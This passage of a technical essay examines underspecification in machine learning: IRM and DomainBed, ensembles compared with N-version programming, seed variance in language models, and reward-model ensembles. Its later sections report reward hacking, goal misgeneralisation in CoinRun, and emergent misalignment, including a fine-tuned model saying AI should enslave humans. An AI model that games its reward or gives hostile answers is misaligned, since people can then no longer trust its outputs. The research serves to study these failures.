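The most direct way to stop a model from using a cue is to leave the cue out of the input. D'Amour and colleagues tried this with the pipeline that predicts acute kidney injury. The records group events into six-hour blocks, and the risk of kidney injury is between 2.2% and 2.4% in every block. But doctors diagnose the condition from blood creatinine, which staff usually measure in a morning routine. A sample taken at another time often means that staff are watching a patient closely. Among records with a creatinine measurement, the risk is 5% to 6% between midnight and noon and about 9% between noon and midnight.

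The researchers removed the timestamp and retrained a network. It scored 0.368 on a measure of how well a model finds rare cases without raising too many false alarms, while the 15 networks trained with the timestamp scored between 0.346 and 0.366. One run isn't enough to show that removing the timestamp helped, but the removal did not visibly hurt performance.

They then trained a small extra output to predict the time of day from the retrained network's internal representation, while keeping the rest of the network fixed. It was right 85% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four blocks of the day. The network could still infer the time of day from other entries, such as which blood tests staff had ordered.

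The score is unchanged either because the model can predict kidney injury equally well without the hospital's routine or because it still uses the routine through other entries. Only the first explanation supports the claim that the constraint removed this dependence without hurting performance. D'Amour and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and report no stress test of the retrained network that would distinguish the two.

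A network that never receives the time automatically passes a test that changes only the time of day, even if it relies on ordering patterns that another hospital doesn't share. The other test, which also removed some blood tests, would be more useful. When it was used to move early-morning records to the evening, one network withdrew 1,700 alerts and a network with a different seed withdrew 1,663, but only 646 of these alerts were the same. If removing the timestamp works as intended, both totals should fall sharply.

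A stronger constraint would penalise the network whenever a second network can recover the time from the first network's representation. DANN uses this idea to hide which environment an image came from. In the comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, it did slightly worse on average than training without such a penalty.

### Learning the requirement from several environments

The other methods need someone to name the cue or the transformation. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, tries to find the cue from data that come from several known environments, such as different hospitals. If ink means melanoma 90% of the time in one hospital and 60% in another, the best weight for ink differs between them. IRM looks for a representation Φ of the input such that one final classifier β is the best choice in every environment:

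$$\min_{\Phi,\beta}\ \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} R^e(\Phi,\beta)\quad\text{such that}\quad \beta\in\arg\min_{b}R^e(\Phi,b)\ \text{for every } e,$$

where $R^e$ is the loss in environment $e$ and $E$ the number of environments. This is hard to solve, so in practice developers add the penalty $\lambda\lVert\nabla_\beta R^e(\Phi,\beta)\rVert^2$ for each environment, which is zero when a small change to β would not improve the classifier there.

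*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses when IRM works. The analysis assumes that data have reliable features, whose relation to the label never changes, and environmental features, whose relation to the label changes between environments. With linear models and unlimited data, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more environments than environmental features, and otherwise relies on environmental features.

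IRM can rely on environmental cues when the training data come from too few environments. Suppose two independent environmental cues are normally distributed with variance 1, and their averages have the same sign as the label. The averages have sizes 2 and 1 at hospital A, and 1 and 2 at hospital B. Neither cue alone is equally reliable at both hospitals, but their sum has an average of size 3 and a variance of 2 at both. The best classifier on the sum is therefore the same at both hospitals, which meets IRM's condition. The sum is also 98% accurate, while a reliable feature with an average of size 1 and a variance of 1 is 84% accurate, so IRM's objective favors using the sum. At a new hospital where both cues have averages of size 1 in the wrong direction, the sum is right only 8% of the time. Data from a third hospital where the averages are 1 and 0 would have prevented this, because no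 weighted sum of the two cues is equally reliable at all three.

Real images contain far more cues than a developer has hospitals to draw data from. The result is worse for non-linear models, because Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that nearly minimises the penalised objective and almost matches the ideal predictor on the training data, but behaves like an ordinarily trained model in environments sufficiently unlike those seen. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that the practical linear version can miss natural invariances even on very simple problems and is extremely sensitive to which samples the developer has.

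### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared IRM and seven other methods with plain training, which minimises the average loss on data pooled from all the training environments. They built a common testbed, DomainBed, with seven image datasets, and trained 45,900 networks. They tested the networks on environments they had not been trained on. The table gives accuracy in percent, first averaged over the datasets and then for one dataset of coloured handwritten digits, in which the relation between colour and label differs between environments.

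| Data used to choose the settings | Plain, average | IRM, average | Plain, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 67.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| One training environment left out at a time | 63.8 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Images from the test environment | 68.9 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No method beat the average of plain training by more than one point, however Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings. IRM had a large lead on the coloured digits only when they chose its settings on the test environment, which a developer can't do for a hospital that hasn't opened yet. This is the λ problem from the linear example. They conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

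On every dataset except the two made from handwritten digits, all the methods in this comparison used strong augmentation, including random crops, colour changes and occasional greyscale, so even plain training was constrained. The result is therefore evidence against expecting an algorithm to discover requirements from a handful of environments, but it is only weak evidence against using requirements that a developer can state.

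Later work has not overturned the 2020 result. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls the strength of plain training on pooled data a persistent puzzle. It quotes the 2025 ERM++ paper's claim that ERM++, a more thoroughly tuned version of plain training, outperforms all recent methods on DomainBed. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites the 2020 result as its direct motivation for running a similar comparison on tasks that combine several kinds of data.

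### When a constraint costs accuracy

The coloured digits also show that a constraint can raise training loss when a misleading cue is useful in the training data. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) compares plain training with a reference model that avoids the misleading cue. On one version of the task, plain training had a loss of 0.36 on the training environments and 1.44 on the test environment. The reference model's losses were 0.57 and 0.58. A developer who required a training loss within 0.1 of the best would have rejected the reference model.

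Constraints can also reduce accuracy when the optimiser handles them badly. With one way of enforcing the IRM penalty, the models satisfied the penalty but learned nothing. Their training and test losses were 0.69 on all three classification tasks, which is the natural logarithm of 2, the loss of a model that gives each of two answers a probability of 50%.

*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) argues that adding a penalty to the loss often causes this kind of damage. It proposes minimising the penalty only among models whose training loss is already optimal:

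$$\min_f\ \text{penalty}(f)\quad\text{such that}\quad f\in\arg\min_{h} R(h).$$

This matches underspecification closely, because the loss defines the near-optimal set and the penalty determines which model is selected from it. It can't fix a structural failure such as the one in the coloured-digit task, where the constraint on the loss would exclude the safer model.

### Checking that the set has narrowed

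If a requirement has narrowed the set, the spread across seeds on the matching stress test should fall. To check, the developer trains several models with the requirement and several without it, then compares them on the held-out test, the matching stress test and at least one stress test for a different behaviour. The average matters as well as the spread, because models with similar scores can share a fault. The stress test for a different behaviour can show whether the requirement has made something else worse.

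Spreads are hard to compare with few runs. If scores follow a bell curve and the developer trains five models with the requirement and five without, the measured standard deviation must be more than 2.5 times as large without the requirement for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the spread has halved, the developer needs about 15 runs of each pipeline.

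There is little published evidence of this kind. The robotics preprint reports results for five seeds, but its symmetric network passes the rotation test by construction. The kidney experiment includes only one retrained network. Strong augmentation reduced variation among the tumour classifiers that Miller and colleagues compared, but those classifiers differed in more than their seeds.

DomainBed provides some indirect evidence on whether IRM narrows the set, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits. When they chose settings on held-out images from the training environments, IRM's standard error was larger than that of plain training on four of the seven datasets, equal on two and smaller on one. The largest difference was 1.9 points for IRM against 0.2 for plain training. Three repetitions can't establish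 that IRM makes results less repeatable, but there is no sign in these results that it narrowed the set.

### Requirements that nobody stated

Each of these methods constrains models only on the property it specifies. D'Amour and colleagues note that constraints have to be specific to an application, which makes general methods hard to develop. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly note that each algorithm for learning invariances assumes a different kind of invariance, and that nobody can test the assumption before data from the new environment is available.

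In the earlier example of a safety case with ten behaviours, each present in 90% of near-optimal models, 35% of the models had all ten. If the developer enforces five of them perfectly, the share rises to 59%, and the other five still depend on the seed. The developer can test for those five because they are in the safety case. Neither the constraints nor the tests will cover an important behaviour that the safety case omits, such as how the classifier handles a camera built after the requirements were written. Two classifiers that both ignore ink perfectly can still give different diagnoses for the same photograph from that camera.

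## Ensembles and the limits of redundancy

Instead of choosing one model, a developer can deploy an ensemble, a group of models that all process the same input and whose answers are combined by a fixed rule, usually an average or a majority vote. If the members are trained from different random seeds, the others can outvote a member with an unusual fault. The benefit depends on how often the members are wrong about the same cases.

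### What averaging removes

Let the error of a model on a case be the difference between its output and the correct value. If each model's error has variance σ² and any two models' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error of $M$ models is

$$\frac{M\sigma^2+M(M-1)\rho\sigma^2}{M^2}=\rho\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{M}.$$

This is the formula for averaging correlated test scores, applied to errors on single cases. With ρ = 0.6, five members reduce the variance to 0.68σ², and adding more cannot reduce it below 0.6σ². Averaging also does not correct a mistake that every member makes, such as overestimating each patient's risk by five points.

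Jordan's calibration property gives a rough estimate of ρ for networks that differ only in seed. In a calibrated two-class task, two runs disagree about as often as one run is wrong. If each run is wrong on 5% of cases, then exactly one is wrong on about 5%, and both are wrong on about 2.5%, compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent. This gives a correlation of about 0.47.

Calibration also limits how much voting can help. On a case that a fraction $q$ of runs label positive, a single run is wrong with probability $2q(1-q)$. A vote among a very large number of runs is wrong with probability $\min(q, 1-q)$, which is always at least half as much, so voting can at best halve the error rate. McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models all got the same 5.4% of ordinary examples wrong, so no vote among them could have an error rate below 5.4%, about a third of a single model's.

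### Difficult inputs in redundant software

Software engineers had the same idea decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a voter compares the outputs as the programs run in parallel. Engineers already used redundant hardware this way, assuming that components wear out independently. In the NASA memorandum *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out when programs would fail independently.

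They imagine a population of programs that programmers might write from the specification. Let θ(x) be the share of that population that fails on input $x$, which measures how difficult the input is. A randomly chosen program fails with probability $p=\mathbb{E}[\theta(X)]$, where the average covers the inputs that occur in use. Two programs chosen independently both fail on $x$ with probability θ(x)², so the chance that both fail on the same input is

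$$\mathbb{E}[\theta(X)^2]=p^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta(X)).$$

Suppose the average failure rate is 1%, but all the failures fall on a tenth of the inputs, where θ is 10%. Two programs then fail together on 0.1 × 0.1² of inputs, or 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 if their failures were independent. A majority vote among three programs fails on 0.28% of inputs, which is lower than 1% but over nine times the rate if failures were independent.

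Eckhardt and Lee proved that independently developed programs fail independently only if θ, the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input, is the same for practically every input. Programs written by teams that never communicate can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder for everyone. Majority voting can even make a system worse. If θ is 60% on one input in 60 and zero elsewhere, a single program fails 1% of the time, but a vote among three fails 1.08% of the time. The failure rate approaches 1.67% as the number of programs grows, because most programs fail on those inputs.

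The model fits neural networks better than it fits programmers because it assumes a random sample of versions, which a developer gets by training with randomly drawn seeds. θ(x) is then the share of training runs that misclassify $x$, which Jordan calls $e_i$.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the best-known experiment on the question. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Once each program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more and compared the outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

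Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while independent failures would have produced about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared faults were mistakes in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first program also failed on all 37.

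Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to introduce N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the student programmers had used a casual process, tested too little and worked on too small a problem. These critics also said that their own experiments had produced different results. About five years after first presenting the experiment, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that none of those experiments had tested whether programs fail independently. They said the critics had counted identical faults in the program text, but programs with different faults can fail on the same input. The reply is one side's account. Its strongest evidence is a NASA study of 20 programs and 921,000 inputs, which also rejected independence and had one of the critics on its team.

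The two sides were partly arguing about different questions. Knight and Leveson's data show a large benefit from N-version programming, and they did not claim that it was useless. A single program failed on about 0.07% of inputs, while a vote among three failed on about 0.004%, some 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about 0.0001% of inputs, over 30 times less often than they measured. Designers who relied on the predicted rate would have believed their system was much safer than it was.

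A measure of benefit can hide this difference. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) defines redundancy effectiveness as the share of the reliability gain expected under independence that voting achieves. A similar calculation on the 1986 failure rates gives about 94%, and the remaining 6% is the gap between the 0.0001% failure rate expected under independence and the 0.004% observed.

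The exact benefit is hard to establish in advance. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed this research in *Modelling software design diversity* and found clear evidence that diverse programs improve reliability, but no agreement on how much. They conclude that an assessor has to estimate the dependence between the programs in each system.

Testing can't supply that estimate at very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such rates. If two flight-control programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours, well within the aviation limit. About 300,000 failure-free hours would support the claim about each program. Without assuming independence,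 showing that the pair meets the limit would take as long as showing that a single program does.

### Forty-eight programs by coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to 23 language models running in five coding tools, and asked each model for one program in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million further inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected if they had failed independently. Changing the tool or the programming language didn't prevent shared failures.

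Ron and colleagues also evaluated all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a majority vote, and 68% of the groups never failed. They regard this as strong evidence that N-version programming with agents is worthwhile.

Much of the improvement in the averages came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times while the other 47 averaged about 173 failures. Most of the remaining failures seem to come from a single mistake. Many programs checked whether three points fit inside a circle by using the circle that passes through all three, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. No trio failed on more than 419 inputs, and 18 programs each failed between 100 and 1,000 times. If those 18 all fail on the same 419 inputs, a trio fails there whenever it contains at least two of them. There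 are 5,406 such trios, almost exactly the number that failed at all (5,452).

The experiment used one specification and one program per combination of tool, model and language, but it still shows a weakness of choosing redundancy over testing. Twenty-seven programs never failed, so a test that detected the circle mistake would have improved reliability more than a vote among three randomly chosen programs.

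### Neural ensembles under shift

Evidence on neural ensembles under distribution shift is mostly about calibration and accuracy. Ovadia and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared ways of estimating a network's uncertainty under shift. Every method's calibration got worse as the shift increased, but ensembles of separately trained networks generally held up best, and a handful of members gave most of the benefit.

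In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe and colleagues (2022) questioned whether redundancy explains the benefits of ensembles. They found that a single larger network could match those benefits, and that an ensemble performed about as well under shift as its better held-out performance would predict. On this view, an ensemble is a way to get a more accurate model, and its performance under shift follows the line that Miller and colleagues describe. A manufacturer would then have little reason to expect an ensemble to handle fog better than any other model with the same held-out score.

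In the fog example, 40% of the models that the pipeline returns fail on 20% of foggy scenes. If these bad models all fail on the same scenes and the good models do not, a majority vote fails on those scenes whenever most of its members are bad. The second row gives the result for a pipeline in which 60% of models are bad.

| Bad models from the pipeline | Chance that one model is bad | Chance that a five-member vote is bad | Chance that a 25-member vote is bad |
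|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 85% |

A larger ensemble behaves more predictably from one training run to the next, but it settles on the behaviour of most models in the near-optimal set, and there is no guarantee that most of them meet the requirement.

D'Amour and colleagues warn that an averaged ensemble can perform worse than a well-chosen member. For example, three classifiers might have weights (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 2) for shape and texture. Their average relies more on texture, so in deployment it does as badly as the second and third members, while the first makes no errors. A stress test in which the cues conflict would identify the first member, and a developer who had run it would have no reason to average.

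### Abstaining when the models disagree

Disagreement between models can also be a warning. In the 1980s, the Airbus A310 had two programs controlling the slats and flaps on its wings, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. A Swedish railway system turned the signals red when its two programs gave different results. This works if there is a safe fallback, such as a red signal or a doctor who takes over the case.

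*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, a July 2025 study of medical images, tested this with neural networks. The researchers used five kinds of image (blood cells, abdominal CT scans, retinal scans, chest X-rays and breast ultrasounds) and four network designs, and trained 50 networks for each of the 20 combinations. Within each combination, the networks differed only in the starting weights of the last layer, which the seed set at random. The other layers started from the same weights, pretrained on ordinary photographs, and all 50 networks were trained on the same hardware. The researchers trained another 500 networks to test the effect of network size.

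The 50 networks differed in accuracy by up to 16 percentage points on breast ultrasounds. Yet the researchers counted only two of the 1,000 networks as distinguishable from the best one, because they required that the confidence intervals for the two error rates not overlap. With only 156 ultrasound test images, a network with a 20% error rate was indistinguishable from one with a 9.6% error rate. Their second test, which compares two networks on the same images, was more sensitive. By that test, only 12% of the other networks of one design were indistinguishable from the best on abdominal CT scans. Whether networks count as "equally valid" therefore depends partly on the size and type of the test, although picking the best of 50 also exaggerates the differences.

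The share of images on which the 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds. Larger networks agreed more often when they were also more accurate. On retinal scans and breast ultrasounds, a larger version of one design gained 4.4 points of accuracy, and the share of images on which all 50 networks agreed rose by 10 and 13 points. On the other three tasks, accuracy and agreement changed little.

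The researchers then formed ensembles of two, five and ten networks that gave a diagnosis only if all members agreed, and otherwise left the case to a person. To measure stability, they compared pairs of ensembles with no members in common. The table gives the results for one network design, EfficientNet-B2.

| Images | Two single networks agree | Two ten-member ensembles agree |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 99.4% | 99.5% |
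| Abdominal CT | 95.9% | 97.6% |
| Retinal scans | 95.3% | 97.0% |
| Chest X-rays | 97.3% | 98.5% |
| Breast ultrasounds | 89.4% | 87.0% |

The second column understates the stability of the ensembles, because a case on which the second ensemble abstains can't count as agreement. That may explain the fall for breast ultrasounds, where the networks disagreed most. The ensembles were also more accurate on the cases they answered, but their coverage (the share of cases they answered) was lower, and it fell further as the ensembles grew.

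On chest X-rays, all members of an ensemble sometimes gave the same wrong diagnosis. The networks had learned from the same images and labels, so they could share a bias that voting and abstention can't detect. Sharing pretrained weights probably made them even more alike. The study used only the standard test images for each dataset, so it does not show whether disagreement would rise on images from a new hospital. The researchers also did not examine how abstention affects doctors' decisions or patients.

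### Why agreement does not prove correctness

A calculation shows why unanimous errors matter. Suppose a task has two possible answers and three kinds of case. On 90% of cases, 99% of networks are right. On another 8%, only 60% are right. On the remaining 2%, every network is wrong because they all learned the wrong cue from the training data. An ensemble of randomly drawn networks answers only when its members are unanimous.

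| Members | Cases answered | Errors among answered cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 94% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 88% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 83% | 2.4% |
| 20 | 76% | 2.6% |

Abstention cuts the error rate by more than half, and an ensemble needs only a few members to get nearly all of that reduction. With five or more members, almost all the remaining errors are cases that every network gets wrong. Adding members then slightly lowers accuracy on the cases the ensemble answers, because it abstains on more of the easy cases but never on the ones every network gets wrong.

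Shift could make this worse. If fog turned another 10% of cases from easy ones into ones that every network gets wrong, a ten-member ensemble would answer 84% of cases instead of 83%, and its error rate on the cases it answered would rise from 2.4% to 14%. A manufacturer that monitored only how often the ensemble abstained would see nothing unusual. If the networks responded to fog differently from one another, abstentions would increase and the manufacturer would notice. Disagreement therefore detects faults that depend on the seed much better than structural failures, and the manufacturer can't know in advance which kind a new shift will cause.

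### What the ensemble adds to a safety case

For certification, an ensemble is a single system made up of its members' frozen weights and the rule that combines them. If it has no failures on a held-out test, the test gives the same upper bound on its failure rate as it would for a single network.

The manufacturer has to test the ensemble as a whole, because tests of the members say surprisingly little about it. Suppose each of three members has a failure rate of 0.1%. If they failed independently, a majority vote would fail on about three cases in a million. Without that assumption, the vote could fail on up to

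$$\frac{3\times 0.1\%}{2}=0.15\%$$

of cases, because a wrong vote needs only two wrong members. An ensemble that answers only when it is unanimous can't give wrong answers more often than its best member does.

A smaller seed spread helps most when the manufacturer retrains. In the fog example, using five members lowers the chance that the next system is bad only from 40% to 32%, so each new version still needs a fog test. Its behaviour under an untested shift is as uncertain as before.

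Ensembles take more computation to run than single models. A car that processes 30 images a second has about 33 milliseconds for each. If one network takes 20 milliseconds, five take 100 on the same processor, so the manufacturer needs more or faster hardware, or smaller networks that may be less accurate. Training time and storage also grow with the number of members. The medical researchers found that five members were enough to reduce conflicting predictions substantially, but other researchers have recommended at least 200 models for methods that resample the training data.

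Distillation can avoid the need to run every member for each prediction by training one model to imitate the ensemble's outputs. Haghighat and colleagues suggest distilling their reconciled models so that an organisation can deploy a single interpretable model. But a distilled model has no members whose disagreement could indicate uncertainty, and it may differ from the ensemble on inputs unlike those used for distillation. If it is a neural network, its training also depends on a random seed. The manufacturer would have to repeat the held-out test and the fog test on the distilled model, because the ensemble's results are for a different system.

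## Language models, reward models and learned goals

A developer can train a skin-lesion classifier 20 times, but usually can't do that with a large language model, because one pretraining run can take months on thousands of processors. People also use a language model's ability to predict the next word of a text for many tasks, from translation to answering medical questions, so there is no single distribution of uses that a held-out test could sample.

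### Language models from different seeds

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far apart language models are when they differ only in seed. In a given context $c$, such as the start of a sentence, a model with weights θ gives each possible next word $w$ a probability $p_\theta(w\mid c)$. The distance between two models is

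$$\sum_w p_\theta(w\mid c)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(w\mid c)}{p_{\theta'}(w\mid c)},$$

which is zero if they make identical predictions. The researchers averaged it over pairs of models and over 4,662 test words (strictly, tokens, which can be parts of words). They used Pythia, a family of open models, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights, with five seeds for each size.

| Training steps | What the models learn | Distance between seeds |
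|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost nothing; every word is about equally likely | Roughly constant |
| 16 to 256 | How common each word is | Falls sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | To use the context | Rises sharply |
| From 2,000 | To use the context better | Falls slowly, and faster in larger models |

At first, the models all learned the same crude rule about common words. Between steps 256 and 2,000, each began to use context in its own way, so the models diverged from each other even though their prediction error fell throughout training.

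The larger models later became more alike, but the smallest differed about as much at the end of training as at the start. Predictions agreed well for common words and words like "the", but for rare words they differed more at the end than at the start. Scale therefore seems to reduce the effect of the seed, but 410 million weights is very small by current standards. An average over ordinary text also may not apply to the unusual requests that matter most for safety.

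Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained the extra Pythia models for *PolyPythias*, using nine new seeds at each size. These models also show predictive multiplicity. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was generally consistent across seeds, but agreement on individual answers was only moderate, with a Cohen's κ of about 0.5 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). If two models choose evenly among four options, a κ of 0.5 means they give the same answer to about 62% of questions.

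Two of the 50 runs, both among the ten of the largest size, were clear outliers with sudden jumps in training loss. Fehlauer and colleagues' sample of seeds included one of these outliers, which may have made their largest models look less alike than usual.

### Reward models that agree until something optimises against them

Developers usually turn a pretrained language model into an assistant by rewarding good answers. People can't score millions of answers, so developers train a reward model, a second network that scores answers, on pairs in which a person has picked the better one. If $r(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the predicted probability that a person prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$ is

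$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1))}}.$$

Only the difference between two answers' scores affects how well a reward model fits preference data, so a model that scores them 3 and 1 fits exactly as well as one that scores them 13 and 11. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) removed this ambiguity with a small penalty that pulls the scores towards zero, but a more serious ambiguity remained.

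Researchers pretrained T5, a Google language model, at three sizes, with five random seeds for each. For each task, they fine-tuned every copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size. The largest models averaged 69.2% accuracy at predicting held-out preferences between assistants' answers, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points.

The reward models then scored a language model's answers as those answers were optimised for high scores, which is a distribution shift. In the simplest method, best-of-$n$, the language model writes $n$ answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. With 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining seeds picked different winners more than half the time, on both the assistant task and a summarising task. Reward models with a different pretraining seed from the one that picked the winner gave it a much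 lower score than that model did, while those with the same pretraining seed still overrated it.

A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that true quality accounts for half the variance in a reward model's scores, errors common to all reward models for 20%, errors from the pretraining seed for another 20%, and errors from the fine-tuning seed for 10%. If all of these are normally distributed, the highest-scoring of 64 answers scores about 2.34 standard deviations above average. A reward model with the same pretraining seed but a different fine-tuning seed would score that answer at 2.11, and one with a different pretraining seed would score it at 1.64. Its true quality would be 1.17. The table gives the true quality, in the same units, of answers picked in other ways.

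| What picks the winner | True quality above average |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.17 |
| Average of five with the same pretraining seed | 1.22 |
| Average of five with different pretraining seeds | 1.34 |
| Average of any number with different pretraining seeds | At most 1.40 |
| A reward model without errors | 1.65 |

Eisenstein and colleagues found the same order. On the summarising task, a larger reward model compared the best-of-64 answers with ordinary ones. The best-of-64 answers won 85.3% of the time when a single reward model picked them, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed, and 90% with an ensemble whose members differed in pretraining seed.

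Reinforcement learning, which trains the language model to earn more reward, causes a larger shift. As training went on, the reward models agreed less about how to rank the answers. In some runs the judge's rating fell while the reward kept rising, because the language model was exploiting the reward model's errors. This is called reward hacking, and it happened most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members differed in pretraining seed. The bell-curve calculation can't reproduce it, because in that calculation a higher score always means higher quality on average.

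Averaging can't correct errors that all the ensemble's members share, and the language models learned to exploit several. Lists appeared in about 8% of the answers that people had judged, but in about half of the assistant's answers after training against the ensemble. Rewarding quality doubled the length of summaries, while rewarding factual accuracy made them shorter, with fewer numbers.

The judge may also share these errors, because it was trained on the same preferences as the reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when the judge was a language model that had not been trained on those preferences.

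Later research has largely looked for ensembles that need less compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs in which several scoring outputs share one network, ensembles of small sets of added weights, and methods that average the weights of several reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the added-weight and weight-averaging methods they knew of varied only the fine-tuning, and so lack the variety that helped most in their experiment. Few developers can afford to get that variety by pretraining a large model five times.

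### The coin at the end of the level

The reward used to train an agent can also be consistent with more than one goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent would earn the same reward whether its goal was to reach the coin or to go to the end of the level.

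When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding obstacles skilfully. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities but acts as if it had a different goal. In a follow-up named after the game, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected randomly placed coins in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%, so most of the standard agent's successes may have been accidental. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin.

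Langosco and colleagues connect this to underspecification, but they also report that the behaviour was consistent across seeds. The training data don't determine the goal, but the agents learn the same one each time, presumably because moving right is easier to learn. As with the networks that always relied on the digit in the four-block images, identical failures across seeds don't prove that the data rewarded the wrong goal.

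Parts of a single agent can learn different goals. The agent has an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates next to the wall at the end of the level, but when the researchers made that wall permeable, the actor went through it all 114 times.

A few training levels in which the goals conflict make a large difference. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, and the agent became much better at pursuing the coin. An agent that collects 59% of randomly placed coins would miss the reward in about 0.8% of all training levels, so it would still count as near-optimal under a tolerance of one percentage point. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

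### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Fine-tuning data can also underspecify what a language model learns. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of unrelated questions 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to these questions. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

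The training examples are compatible with both "write insecure code" and "act maliciously". When the user in the examples explicitly asked for insecure code, such as for teaching, the broad effect did not appear.

Few published results isolate the effect of the seed on emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned an open model on insecure code with five seeds and on secure code with five, and the averages of the two groups separated after about 40 steps. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports an average rate of 18.0% with a standard deviation of 19.0 points, but that spread includes differences between five models as well as five seeds. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning-rate schedule instead. They looked for a run that fitted the narrow data equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found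 no strong example. The differences between runs shrank as they collected more evaluation data, which suggests that the runs share a tendency, like the agent's preference for moving right.

The rate of misalignment is very sensitive to other details. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that seemingly minor properties of the training data changed the behaviour, and *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reduced misalignment significantly by switching the same content between a coding format and an advice format. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight models and found that models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in which kinds they showed.

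Researchers have tried to control what a model learns when the examples leave it open. Concept ablation fine-tuning suppresses the part of the model's internal activity that corresponds to an unwanted concept, so the model must fit the examples without it. Betley and colleagues cite research in which such suppression substantially reduced misalignment, but the effect depends on which part is suppressed. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, suppressing a direction taken from an insecure-code model increased misalignment in a model trained on medical advice, while suppressing the medical model's own direction reduced it.

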